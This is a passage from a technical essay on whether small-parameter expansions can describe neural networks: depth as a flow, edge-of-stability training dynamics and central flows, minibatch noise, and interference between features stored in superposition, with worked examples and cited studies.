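| Error after L layers | L^(−3/2) | L^(−1/2) |
| Excess loss | L^(−3) | L^(−1) |

In the language models they measured, neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated. To estimate how loss depends on depth, they fitted a formula with separate terms for width, depth and data to about 200 training results from the Chinchilla models. The depth term fell as L^(−1.2 ± 0.3). This exponent is close to the prediction for averaging and far from the prediction for a smooth flow. It is also consistent with Chizat's sampling error, whose square falls as 1/L.

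An exponent near 1 can occur whether or not the path is smooth. Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks to imitate a 128-layer network. When the larger network's layers shared weights, which makes the path smooth, the exponent rose from about 1 early in training to about 3. When the layers had independent weights, it stayed near 1. But it was also near 1 for a smooth path when the larger network's outputs were sharply peaked, because training was too slow to finish. Language models often make sharply peaked predictions too.

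The directions of the updates are harder to reconcile with a smooth flow. Along such a flow, neighbouring updates should differ by only about 1/L of their own size, but two perpendicular updates of equal length differ by √2 times that length at any depth. We can always write a residual layer as an Euler step, and *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks* (2026) replaces these steps in pretrained models with more accurate integration methods. This conversion does not show that the layers already followed an underlying flow, because training fitted each layer to work as a single step.

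Nearly perpendicular updates can still share a small common component, which can dominate a long sum, like the shared variable C in the first section. It dominates once the cosine between any two updates exceeds 1/L, which is about 0.04 for 24 layers, but here the common component is the useful signal. The correlations that Gahtan and colleagues found are also compatible with perpendicular updates, because their measure compares how two layers arrange a set of inputs and ignores rotations.

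The layers can't all be copies of one another. Liu and colleagues gave Pythia-12b the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and traced which states led it to predict "Seattle". One group of layers gathered facts about the Space Needle, and a later group extracted the city. If averaging happens only within such groups, the random error depends on the number of layers in a group rather than on L. With ten layers in a group, it would be about 1/√10, or 0.3.

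Fahim and Karim (2026) report in *The Depth Delusion* that adding layers eventually increases the loss. Their 64-layer model with about 7 billion parameters had a loss of 2.42, compared with 2.30 for a wider 32-layer model. However, they used a single random seed and the same learning rate at every depth, and the CompleteP experiments suggest that such a comparison disadvantages deeper models.

### Layers that act abruptly

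Some layers cannot be small steps in either picture. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the seventh layer of Qwen3-4B makes the first token's activations several hundred times larger. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) locates the jump in the larger Qwen3-8B at the same layer's MLP, and finds that two MLPs near the end of the network cancel it. Between the jump and its cancellation, the other parts' contributions to the affected coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than these activations.

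For such a coordinate, the MLP's output is roughly λ(s·h)², where h is the normalised input, s is a fixed direction and λ is very large. A token whose h points along s therefore receives a huge update, while most tokens receive an ordinary one. An expansion in small steps fails for the huge updates, but it may not be needed there. Shi and colleagues found that the enlarged state hardly depends on the input text, so one could treat it as a known constant. One could also compute the first and last layers without assuming small steps and use the expansion only for the middle layers. The huge updates seem inessential to good performance, since Sun and colleagues suppressed them by changing the normalisation without making the models worse at predicting text.

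### What small steps leave uncontrolled

Even if every update were small, the layers would still interact. In the example with f(x) = x, adding up the updates as if each layer received the original input gives 1 + 1 = 2, while the true factor is close to 2.718. Each pair of layers interacts with strength 1/L², but there are about L²/2 pairs, so their total effect does not shrink with depth. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, though it still mattered for the prediction. This is evidence that interactions are weak there, which small updates alone would not guarantee.

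A flow can also turn a Gaussian distribution into one that is far from Gaussian. Suppose the input is a standard Gaussian and each layer adds (3/L)x(1 − x²), which pushes x towards 1 or −1. For large L, about 92 percent of the outputs are within 0.1 of 1 or −1. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance has only about 10 percent of its probability there, and this difference does not shrink as L increases.

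## Is the learning rate a small parameter?

The relevant parameter is the learning rate η times the curvature of the loss, which need not be small even though η is small in most training runs. Training on the full dataset drives this product up to about 2 in the sharpest directions, which is too large for an expansion in its powers to work. Language models also spend much of their training near the corresponding threshold.

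If the product stayed small, we could treat training as a smooth path called gradient flow, in which the weights w obey

dw/dt = −∇L(w),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss L. Gradient descent is Euler's method for this equation with step size η. Training starts from random weights with a known distribution, so the flow and its corrections would lead from a start we understand to the final weights.

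### The first correction

In backward error analysis, we keep the discrete steps and adjust the flow until it passes through them. Suppose the flow runs on a modified loss L + ηM. In time η it moves the weights by

−η∇L − η²∇M + (η²/2)H∇L + …,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. A step of gradient descent moves them by −η∇L alone, so the two η² terms must cancel, which requires ∇M = ½H∇L. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so M = ¼‖∇L‖². To this order, gradient descent follows the flow on

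L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

Barrett and Dherin derived this correction in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) and showed that it reduces the error of a single step from order η² to η³. A fixed time interval contains about 1/η steps, so the total error falls from order η to η². Including correction terms up to order n reduces the error per step to order η^(n+2), according to *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023).

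We can check the formula on the quadratic loss L = ½λw², where λ is the curvature. Gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηλ at each step, gradient flow multiplies it by e^(−ηλ), and the corrected flow multiplies it by e^(−ηλ − (ηλ)²/2).

| ηλ | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Corrected flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.535 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.223 |
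| 1.5 | −0.500 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| 2.1 | −1.100 | 0.122 | 0.014 |

The exponents are the first terms of log(1 − ηλ) = −ηλ − (ηλ)²/2 − (ηλ)³/3 − …, a series that converges only for ηλ below 1. Above 1, gradient descent jumps across the minimum at every step, which a one-dimensional flow cannot do. Above 2, each jump is longer than the last and gradient descent diverges.

Only the product ηλ appears in these formulas. If we multiply the loss by ten and divide η by ten, training takes the same steps, so we cannot judge from η alone whether the steps are small. In a network, each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in weight space with its own curvature, and therefore its own ηλ. The largest curvature is called the sharpness, and from here on λ refers to it.

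### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step. As long as ηλ was below 2, the sharpness λ nearly always kept rising. Once it passed 2/η, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude and the loss jumped, but training did not diverge. The sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η while the loss continued to fall over longer stretches, a regime they named the edge of stability. This contradicts the assumption in classical theory that a well-chosen learning rate keeps ηλ below 2 throughout training.

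A smaller learning rate only postpones this. When they cut η from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only at the new threshold. In an image network that followed gradient flow almost exactly, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. At that peak, ηλ stays below 2 only if the learning rate is below 0.0009, and below 0.1 only if it is below 0.000045. They considered any learning rate small enough to avoid the edge to be completely unreasonable for standard networks on this task. Wider networks sharpened less, and in the lazy limit of infinite width they should not sharpen at all.

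Barrett and Dherin suggested that their correction holds over much of the range of learning rates used in practice. Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested it on a small convolutional network in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024). Before training reached the edge of stability, the corrected flow followed gradient descent slightly more closely than plain gradient flow did, but plain gradient flow was already close. At the edge, both flows drifted away from the path of gradient descent.

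Below the edge, gradient flow can approximate gradient descent well even where ηλ is above 1. In a valley of fixed shape, both approach the bottom as long as ηλ is below 2, so the difference between them in the steep direction soon disappears. No proof explains how well gradient flow does in real networks. The known bounds on its error grow exponentially with time, at a rate set by the most negative curvature, and are far larger than the error seen in practice.

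### Why the failure spreads to other directions

Only a few directions are usually at the edge. In one stretch of training a small vision transformer, there were three. The oscillations also push the weights in other directions, so it isn't enough to treat those few separately and keep the expansion for the rest.

Suppose the weights are at w̄ + xu, where u is the sharpest direction and x is the current displacement along it. The gradient there is

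∇L(w̄) + xλu + ½x²∇λ + …,

where ∇λ is the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest. The second term changes sign with x and drives the oscillation. The third has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so every step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness. When the oscillation becomes large, this push brings ηλ back below 2 and the oscillation dies down. Alex Damian and colleagues had identified this feedback in 2022, and it explains why training does not diverge.

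The central flow of Cohen and colleagues averages over the oscillation. The average of x is zero, but x² has an average σ², which leaves

dw/dt = −[∇L + ½σ²∇λ].

They then choose σ² so that the sharpness stays at 2/η, which gives

σ² = −2(∇λ·∇L)/‖∇λ‖².

With this value, the extra term exactly cancels the part of the gradient that would increase the sharpness. The term is as large as that part and has no factor of η, so it is not a small correction to gradient flow. When several directions are at the edge, σ² is replaced by a covariance matrix, which is found by solving a small optimisation problem.

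A two-variable example from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, makes this concrete. The loss is

½(y + x)x² − ε(x + y),

with ε small. At the bottom of the valley, where x is nearly zero, the curvature across it is about y. Gradient flow increases y forever. With η = 0.3, gradient descent increases y only to about 2/η = 6.7 and then fluctuates around that value. The gradient in y is ½x² − ε, which averages to zero when the mean of x² is 2ε. For ε = 0.01, the oscillation therefore has a typical size of 0.14.

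### How well central flows work

Cohen and colleagues tested central flows on six small networks: a convolutional network, a 20-layer ResNet, a vision transformer, an LSTM, a four-layer sequence transformer of width 32 and a Mamba model. The first three learned to classify 1,000 small photographs, and the other three learned to sort eight numbers. They used gradient descent and two versions of RMSProp (Adam without momentum), all on the full batch.

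In most of these runs, the central flow stayed close to the real weights while gradient flow moved steadily away from them. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the variance of the oscillations, even though the oscillations looked erratic. It was less accurate at large learning rates, after large spikes in the gradient, and in networks with ReLU activations. It also did worse with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, than with squared error.

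Other flows follow the size of the oscillation over time instead of assuming that the sharpness is already at its threshold. *Edge Flow* (2026) compares one of them with the central flow on a convolutional network and finds the two flows closer to each other than either is to gradient descent. Some of each flow's gap from gradient descent must be the oscillation itself, which neither smooth path contains. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) extends central flows to momentum, Adam and AdamW. In its experiments, the new flows tracked training both before and at the edge of stability.

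### Is the central flow a controlled approximation?

The original derivation is not controlled. It truncates the expansion of the loss at third order and relies on the experimental observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η instead of deriving it. Taking η to zero cannot justify the derivation, because the edge of stability disappears in that limit.

Berthier found a different small parameter, ε, in a loss of the form g + εh, where g is a steep valley and εh is a gentle slope along its floor. The weights cross the valley at every step, the size of the oscillation varies over about 1/√ε steps, and the weights drift along the floor over about 1/ε steps. As ε goes to zero, these three timescales separate, and the central flow is the leading term of an expansion in √ε. The next term is of relative order √ε, which is 0.1 when ε = 0.01 and 0.01 when ε = 0.0001.

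This gives central flows a stronger justification, but Berthier describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. The method matches terms order by order without bounding the remainder. It also assumes that the limiting path stays where ηλ is at most 2, and Berthier can construct losses for which this is false. The evidence that real networks have such steep valleys is mostly qualitative. For example, successive steps tend to point in opposite directions.

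### Minibatch noise

Language models do not train on the full batch. Each step uses a random batch of B examples, which adds noise to the gradient with variance proportional to 1/B. For small η, a stochastic differential equation approximates the result:

dw = −∇L dt + √(η/B) C^(1/2) dW,

where C is the covariance of the gradients of single examples and dW is the increment of a continuous random walk. The noise depends on η and B only through their ratio. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) therefore predicts that multiplying both by the same factor leaves the course of training, measured in passes through the data, nearly unchanged.

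*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) gives the usual standard of accuracy for such an equation. Over a fixed training time, the average of any reasonable function of the weights must be within Cη^α of its true value, where the constant C does not depend on η. An equation that meets this standard is a controlled approximation to the average over random choices of batches, but it does not predict where a particular run ends up.

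The quadratic loss shows when the approximation fails. If the noise has constant variance, the weight ends up fluctuating around the minimum, and its true variance is larger than the equation predicts by a factor of

1/(1 − ηλ/2).

The factor is 1.05 at ηλ = 0.1, 2 at ηλ = 1, and 20 at ηλ = 1.9. So the small parameter is again ηλ, and the equation is least reliable in the sharpest directions. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) also explains why the scaling rule fails when the learning rate is large or the batch is small.

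Minibatch noise usually keeps the sharpness of the full loss below 2/η, but a related quantity still reaches that threshold. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) measures the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient. The average of this curvature rose during training and then hovered around 2/η at every batch size tested. Cohen and colleagues regard finding a central flow for minibatch training as an open problem, because random steps may not oscillate around any predictable path.

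### Measurements on language models

Most language models train with AdamW, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. The relevant curvature is then the preconditioned sharpness, the largest curvature after rescaling the weights in the same way. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, give its threshold as

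(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where γ is the strength of weight decay and β₁ sets how much of the previous steps' gradients the optimiser carries forward. With the common choice β₁ = 0.9 and little weight decay, the threshold is about 38/η.

In their GPT-style transformers, the preconditioned sharpness fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed at the threshold while the rate was constant, and rose again as the rate decayed. They also studied OLMo-2 7B, an open model trained on 4 trillion tokens. Calculating the sharpness in full takes too much compute at that size, so they looked for the smallest step along the current update that would increase the loss, which takes only five or six runs of the network. After an early drop, the curvature measured this way rose for the rest of training. This shows that large models sharpen too, but not how close they are to the threshold.

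In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested for the edge more directly in over 100 training runs of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each of more than 3,000 checkpoints, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, compensated for negative curvature, and simulated training at several learning rates. At many checkpoints, the simulation diverged at a learning rate close to the one used in the real run. In one example, the simulation was stable at the real run's learning rate but diverged when they raised the rate by 20 percent.

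Below a certain batch size, however, the simulations stayed bounded at every learning rate tried, except early in training. A large enough cut in the learning rate also kept training away from the edge for the rest of the run, but after smaller cuts the sharpness could rise back to it. The last part of a training run, when the learning rate is lowest, may therefore be the easiest to describe with a flow, though the flow would have to start from weights already shaped by training at the edge. Leaving the edge also does not necessarily make the parameter small. If a cut lowers ηλ from 2 to 1 in plain gradient descent, the noise formula above is still wrong by a factor of two.

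Negative curvature is a separate problem, and lowering the learning rate does not remove it. Cai and colleagues found negative curvature at every stage of training, usually less than a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature, λ. If it is one percent as strong as λ and ηλ is 2, an error along that direction grows by 2 percent per step, or about sevenfold in 100 steps. In a real network the curvature keeps changing, so errors need not keep growing at this rate, but proving a bound for a long training run requires ruling out such sustained growth.

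For adaptive optimisers, the predictions about noise have a mixed record. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives a rule that the learning rate should grow as the square root of the batch size, together with changes to the other settings. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) tested the learning-rate part on a model with 30 million parameters. When the batch size increased from 1 to 1,024, the best learning rate grew about threefold, whereas the rule predicts 32-fold. *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a rule of this kind kept the loss constant up to a critical batch size but failed beyond it.

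Backward error analysis gives a different correction for Adam, involving the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) reports that the correction usually makes this sum harder to reduce, rather than penalising it.

### From the path of the weights to the behaviour of the network

Even a perfect theory of the path the weights take during training would leave most of the estimation problem unsolved, because it would only predict the final weights, which a mechanistic estimate already takes as input.

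Cohen and colleagues never use the fact that the loss comes from a neural network. Their theory shows that a larger learning rate keeps training in regions of lower sharpness, but not how this changes what the network learns. Computing a central flow also requires the gradient over the whole training set at every moment, along with the sharpest directions and how their curvatures change. This means running the network on data many times, which takes much more computation than ordinary training.

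The flow does predict some averages. For a quantity f, such as the loss, the average over the oscillations is approximately

f(w) + ½ Σᵢⱼ (∂²f/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ) Σᵢⱼ*,

where Σ* is the predicted covariance of the oscillations. But this is an average over nearby training steps, and evaluating f(w) still means averaging over inputs. A smooth path could be more useful to someone who updates an explanation of the network at each training step, because the explanation would then need to change only a little at a time.

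## How small is the interference between features stored in superposition?

On a typical input, the interference on any one feature is about √(k/n) times a feature's strength, where k is the number of active features and n is the width of the layer. With the values researchers usually assume for language models, √(k/n) is between 0.1 and 0.3. But a layer may store a million features, so even if errors are rare for each feature, a substantial number can occur on every input. The estimate also assumes that features are sparse, nearly independent and arranged as if at random, and trained networks only partly meet the last two assumptions.

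### Storing more features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space. If feature j has strength xⱼ and direction aⱼ, a vector of length 1, the activations are h = Σ xⱼaⱼ. At most n directions can be perpendicular to one another in n dimensions. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models have vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and may also represent millions of concepts, all in a few thousand dimensions. Many of the directions must therefore overlap, so reading one feature also picks up part of the others.

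Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, showed that small networks accept this cost when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. In their artificial data, each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the features x into a smaller number of dimensions and then reconstructed them as

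x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where the columns of W are the feature directions and b is a bias. When features were active most of the time, the network gave one dimension to each of the most important features and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them along overlapping directions, at first in opposite pairs. Without the ReLU, it never stored more features than it had dimensions.

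*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case. Two features, each independently equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share a single number h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) recovers x₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers x₂, unless both features are active and cancel. That happens with probability p², so the total squared error averages 2p². Storing only one of the two features gives an average error of p. At p = 0.01, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. A linear readout does much worse because it can explain only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are.

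### The size of the overlaps

The overlap of two directions aᵢ and aⱼ is the inner product of their unit vectors. For random directions in n dimensions, it averages zero and its square averages exactly 1/n. If the first of n perpendicular axes lies along aᵢ, the overlap is the first coordinate of aⱼ. The squared coordinates of aⱼ add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/n. The typical size of an overlap is therefore about 1/√n.

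Reading feature i along its own direction gives

aᵢ·h = xᵢ + Σ xⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ), summed over the other features j.

If k other features are active with strength 1, the interference is a sum of k terms of size 1/√n with random signs, so its standard deviation is √(k/n). If the strengths differ, the sum of their squares replaces k. Strong features are then easy to read, but the interference can hide weak ones.

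Training could look for a better arrangement than a random one, but there is little to gain. Take the table of all overlaps between F directions, with F larger than n. It has F ones on its diagonal and at most n non-zero eigenvalues. The eigenvalues add up to F, so their squares add up to at least F²/n, and this is also the sum of the squares of all the entries. Subtracting the diagonal and dividing by the F(F − 1) remaining entries shows that the mean squared overlap is at least

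(F − n) / (n(F − 1)).

The largest overlap between features is at least the square root of the smallest possible mean squared overlap, a limit called the Welch bound. For a million features in n = 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.01559, while the typical (root-mean-square) overlap of random directions is 0.01563. No arrangement of these features can therefore reduce the typical overlap by more than about 0.2 percent compared with random directions.

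The largest overlap among a million random directions is about 0.11, which is above the bound. Meeting the bound requires every pair to overlap equally, and Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that this is possible for at most n(n + 1)/2 directions. Reading each feature along a direction other than its own does not bring interference below the floor either. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a short proof that the same formula applies to any linear readout that responds with strength 1 to its own feature.

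### A million readings at once

Suppose n = 4,096, k = 64 and F is about a million, and the next layer treats a feature as active if its reading exceeds 0.5. The noise in each reading has a standard deviation of √(64/4,096) = 0.125. Readings average 1 for active features and 0 for inactive ones, so both averages are four standard deviations from the cutoff. A Gaussian variable goes that far in a given direction about once in 32,000 draws. The layer therefore misses one of the 64 active features on about one input in 500. But about 32 of the million inactive features exceed the cutoff on each input, so about a third of the features the layer treats as active are actually inactive.

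The Gaussian assumption is safe here if the directions are random. The activations h depend only on the directions of the active features, so every inactive direction is random relative to h. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Ball and the Box* that for Gaussian random directions, the readings of inactive features, given h, are exactly independent Gaussian variables.

The harm done by the 32 false readings depends on how the network uses them. A ReLU with a bias of −0.5 passes on only the part of a reading above 0.5. This part is about 0.03 for a typical false reading and 0.5 for a true one, so the false readings contribute about 0.9 in total and the true ones about 32. Without a filter, the squared interference summed over all the features would be F/n times the squared signal, or 244 times here. Raising the cutoff to 0.65 also helps, reducing false readings and misses together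 to about one for every four inputs.

With the cutoff at 0.5, the number of false readings is roughly

F e^(−n/(8k)),

apart from a factor that changes slowly. It falls exponentially as k/n shrinks, but it starts from F, so k/n has to be below about 1/(8 ln F) before false readings become rare. For 64 active features out of a million, this requires a width of about 7,100. According to the formulas that Li and colleagues prove for large k, the best cutoff reduces the requirement to about 4,200. Computing with the features needs more room. A single layer that detects every pair of active features, with no errors on most inputs, would need a width of about 12,400.

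### Most inputs or every input

The noise is only √(k/n) because the overlaps have random signs. If an adversary activated only features that overlap feature i with the same sign, the interference would be at least about k/√n. In the example this is 1, as large as the signal. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that for one linear readout to work on every combination of k active features, the width has to grow almost as fast as k². This holds whatever directions the network stores features in, even if it reads them along different ones.

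Most combinations of active features need much less width. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) proves that a width of order k log F is enough for them. With k = 64 and a million features in random directions, the bound gives a width of about 9,800 for a 99 percent chance that every reading on a given input is within 0.5 of its true value. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap as a limit on how many features can be active, which is of order n/log F for almost all patterns of activity but only of order √n if it must hold for every pattern, even in the best arrangements they study.

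So √(k/n) is a small parameter for typical inputs, with a proven bound on the errors, as long as which features are active together is independent of which directions overlap. We have little reason to expect this independence in a trained transformer, because training adjusts the directions to inputs in which some features regularly occur together.

### When features occur together

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, repeated the toy-model experiment with real text. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common words such as prepositions. Each of about 1.6 million training examples recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. They used the same kind of ReLU network as Elhage and colleagues.

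Words that often occur together had overlapping directions. The months formed a circle, with words like "Christmas" and "summer" close to the months they appear with. When "December" is present, its interference on "Christmas" helps the network reconstruct that word. At a width of 200, related words formed distinct clusters. The clusters were weaker at a width of 800, but reappeared when training included weight decay, which penalises large weights.

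Prieto and colleagues explain this with a linear network. If the features vary together in at most n independent ways, the network can reconstruct them perfectly, and the interference on feature i is

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ,

where wᵢ is the feature's direction, now shorter than 1, and we measure xᵢ from its mean. The interference supplies exactly the part of the signal that the short direction leaves out. The squared weights then add up to only n, whereas giving each feature a direction of length 1 and filtering with a ReLU takes about F. Narrow layers and weight decay therefore favour the overlapping arrangement. Language models often use weight decay, and researchers have found similar clusters and circles in them, so I think the same mechanism probably operates there, although a word-reconstruction network is much simpler than a transformer.

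For our estimate, the trouble is that interference of this kind does not cancel. If features that are active together have an average overlap of c, they add about kc to a reading, which equals the random noise when

c = 1/√(kn).

In the example this is 0.002, an eighth of the typical overlap between random directions. Like the weak shared component in the first section, it would be too small to notice in individual pairs. Stronger overlaps can make an inactive feature look fully active. For example, ten active features that each overlap it by 0.1 add 1 to its reading.

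On ordinary text such a reading may be a good guess, since related features tend to appear together. It is more likely to be wrong on an unusual combination, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July". The error measured on ordinary text may therefore be much lower than the error on unusual text. One remedy would be to calculate the average interference from the covariance of the features and treat only the remainder as noise, much as cumulant propagation tracks the covariance of neurons. But this requires knowing the features and how often each pair occurs together.

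### Overlaps in trained networks

Liu, Liu and Gore measured overlaps in four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the final output matrix as that feature's direction. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/n, as it would for random directions.

They also found that the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as n^(−0.91 ± 0.04). They attribute this largely to interference, whose square falls as 1/n. Ghosh and colleagues found an exponent of only 0.52 when they varied width alone. In the four families, wider models generally also have more layers, so some of the improvement may come from depth.

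An average can hide large differences between features. In toy models that Liu, Liu and Gore trained on features of unequal frequency, the strongly represented features, mostly common ones, had overlaps close to the theoretical minimum, but the rarer features overlapped more. The average over all pairs is also a poor measure of overlap that the pairs share. If every pair in the example had an extra overlap of 0.002, the mean square of the interference would double, but the mean squared overlap would rise by 1.6 percent.

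Borobia and colleagues studied the directions in 40 published matrices. Most came from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The others came from a language model's MLPs. For each matrix, they calculated the lowest mean squared interference that any linear readout could achieve and divided it by the theoretical floor.

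| Directions | Interference relative to the floor |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| Autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
| The 40 published matrices | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |

Being close to the floor therefore doesn't indicate an efficient arrangement, because random directions are even closer. The excess in the published matrices seems to come from what the models learned, since autoencoders trained with the same method on a model with random weights had almost none. That comparison used only one pair of models.

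Even the largest excess, 20 percent in the mean square, makes the typical interference only about 10 percent larger. This supports the 1/√n estimate as an average over all pairs of features, but it doesn't guarantee that a network can tell particular features apart. Borobia and colleagues point out that a dictionary made of several copies of the same n perpendicular directions reaches the floor exactly, yet no method could tell a feature from its copy. They also calculated how many features can be active before, for at least one feature, every linear readout with a cutoff must fail on at least one pattern. For the published matrices the limit was between 13 and 45, and for the same number of random directions it was 4 to 40 higher.

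### Counting the features

To use √(k/n) for a real model we need k, and to count false readings we also need F. Researchers usually take both from a sparse autoencoder, but they choose F, the dictionary size, before training. In the common TopK design they also choose k, because the autoencoder keeps only the k strongest entries for each input.

*Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) lists autoencoders for six language models. Each autoencoder's dictionary has four times as many entries as the model has dimensions, and k is set to 2 percent of the entries. The noise estimate is therefore √0.08, or 0.28, for all six, regardless of the models' internals. Borobia and colleagues analysed another set, in which k is 64 for every dictionary of the small model Pythia-160m, although the largest dictionary has 16 times as many entries as the smallest.

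| Case | n | F | k | Noise √(k/n) | False readings above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4,096 | 1,000,000 | 64 | 0.13 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 16,384 | 328 | 0.28 | 620 |
| Pythia-160m, smallest dictionary | 768 | 4,096 | 64 | 0.29 | 170 |
| Pythia-160m, largest dictionary | 768 | 65,536 | 64 | 0.29 | 2,700 |

The last column is an estimate that assumes random directions and equal strengths. Still, the two Pythia rows describe the same model, and their estimated numbers of false readings differ by a factor of 16 because of a choice the researchers made.

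A larger dictionary can contain different features, not just more of them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that, if features can combine freely enough, any dictionary with even one entry fewer than the right one must use twice as many entries on some inputs to describe every input exactly. So k is only meaningful for a particular dictionary. F is no more certain, because autoencoders often split one feature into several entries, and some entries are never active. Shi, Li and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests, so a good score does not show that a dictionary contains the network's own features.

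The network may also store features that these autoencoders cannot find. A standard autoencoder reads each feature with one linear step and a cutoff. Methods that correct their estimates over several steps can recover many more simultaneously active features from the same width. Transformers can in principle run such methods across their layers. Vompa argues that if trained models do this, they can pack features more densely than a standard autoencoder can read.

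## Can interference be bounded through many layers of computation?

Interference can be bounded through many layers in hand-built networks if features are either on or off and few are on at once. These networks round the interference away between steps of the computation, so it never builds up. There is only weak evidence that trained language models do anything similar.

Storing features is easier than computing with them. When a layer computes new features from noisy readings, the noise enters the results, and the next layer adds noise of its own.

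### Computing many ANDs with few neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts with the AND of two features, which is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can compute it as ReLU(x + y − 1). But a million features form about 500 billion pairs, too many for each to have its own neuron.

If few features are active at once, the pairs can share neurons. Each neuron connects to a small random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it outputs the number of its active features minus one, or zero if none is active. To read the AND of two features, we average the outputs of the neurons that connect to both.

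If each of 10,000 neurons has a 5 percent chance of connecting to any given feature, each pair of features shares about 25 neurons. When only those two features are on, all 25 neurons output 1, so their average is 1. When only one of the two is on, together with one unrelated feature, the average should be 0. But about one in 20 of the shared neurons also connects to the unrelated feature and outputs 1, so the average is 0.05. With ten unrelated features on, it reaches 0.5, and we can no longer tell whether the answer is 0 or 1.

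The error therefore depends mainly on k, the number of active features, and very little on F, the total number of features. For a fixed k, Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needed to keep every AND within ε of its true value grows only as 1/ε² times a power of log F. Other two-input gates can be computed from AND and the inputs. For example, x OR y equals x + y − (x AND y).

This assumes that every feature arrives on an input of its own. If the features arrive in superposition, the layer has to read them from n numbers, and each reading carries noise of about √(k/n). A neuron that connects to a fraction 1/√n of the features adds up F/√n such readings. Their errors have random signs, so the total noise is about

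√(F/√n) × √(k/n).

For fixed k, this is small only if F is well below n^(3/2).

### Rounding the noise away

The ANDs come out with some noise, and feeding them straight into another AND layer could make the error grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correction layer between every two AND layers:

1. Read every feature from the incoming activations.
2. Write each reading onto a new random set of about √(n/k) neurons, with random signs. This pattern is the feature's codeword.
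3. Round each neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. A staircase built from eight ReLUs does this, and it is flat within 1/3 of each whole number.

Without noise, every neuron would hold a whole number before rounding, because features are 0 or 1 and codewords contain only 0, 1 and −1. If the noise on each neuron is below 1/3, rounding removes it completely, so none of the incoming error carries over. The new codewords overlap slightly, which leaves a new error of about √(k/n) in each feature.

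The construction therefore keeps interference bounded through many layers without relying on an expansion in a small parameter. Earlier noise disappears below the threshold, but the guarantee fails above it.

Rounding also fails where the codewords of three or more active features add up to more than 2 on one neuron. To keep such collisions rare, the proof assumes that k is below n^(1/3), which is 16 at a width of 4,096 and 25 at 16,384. The computation has to be this sparse at every layer.

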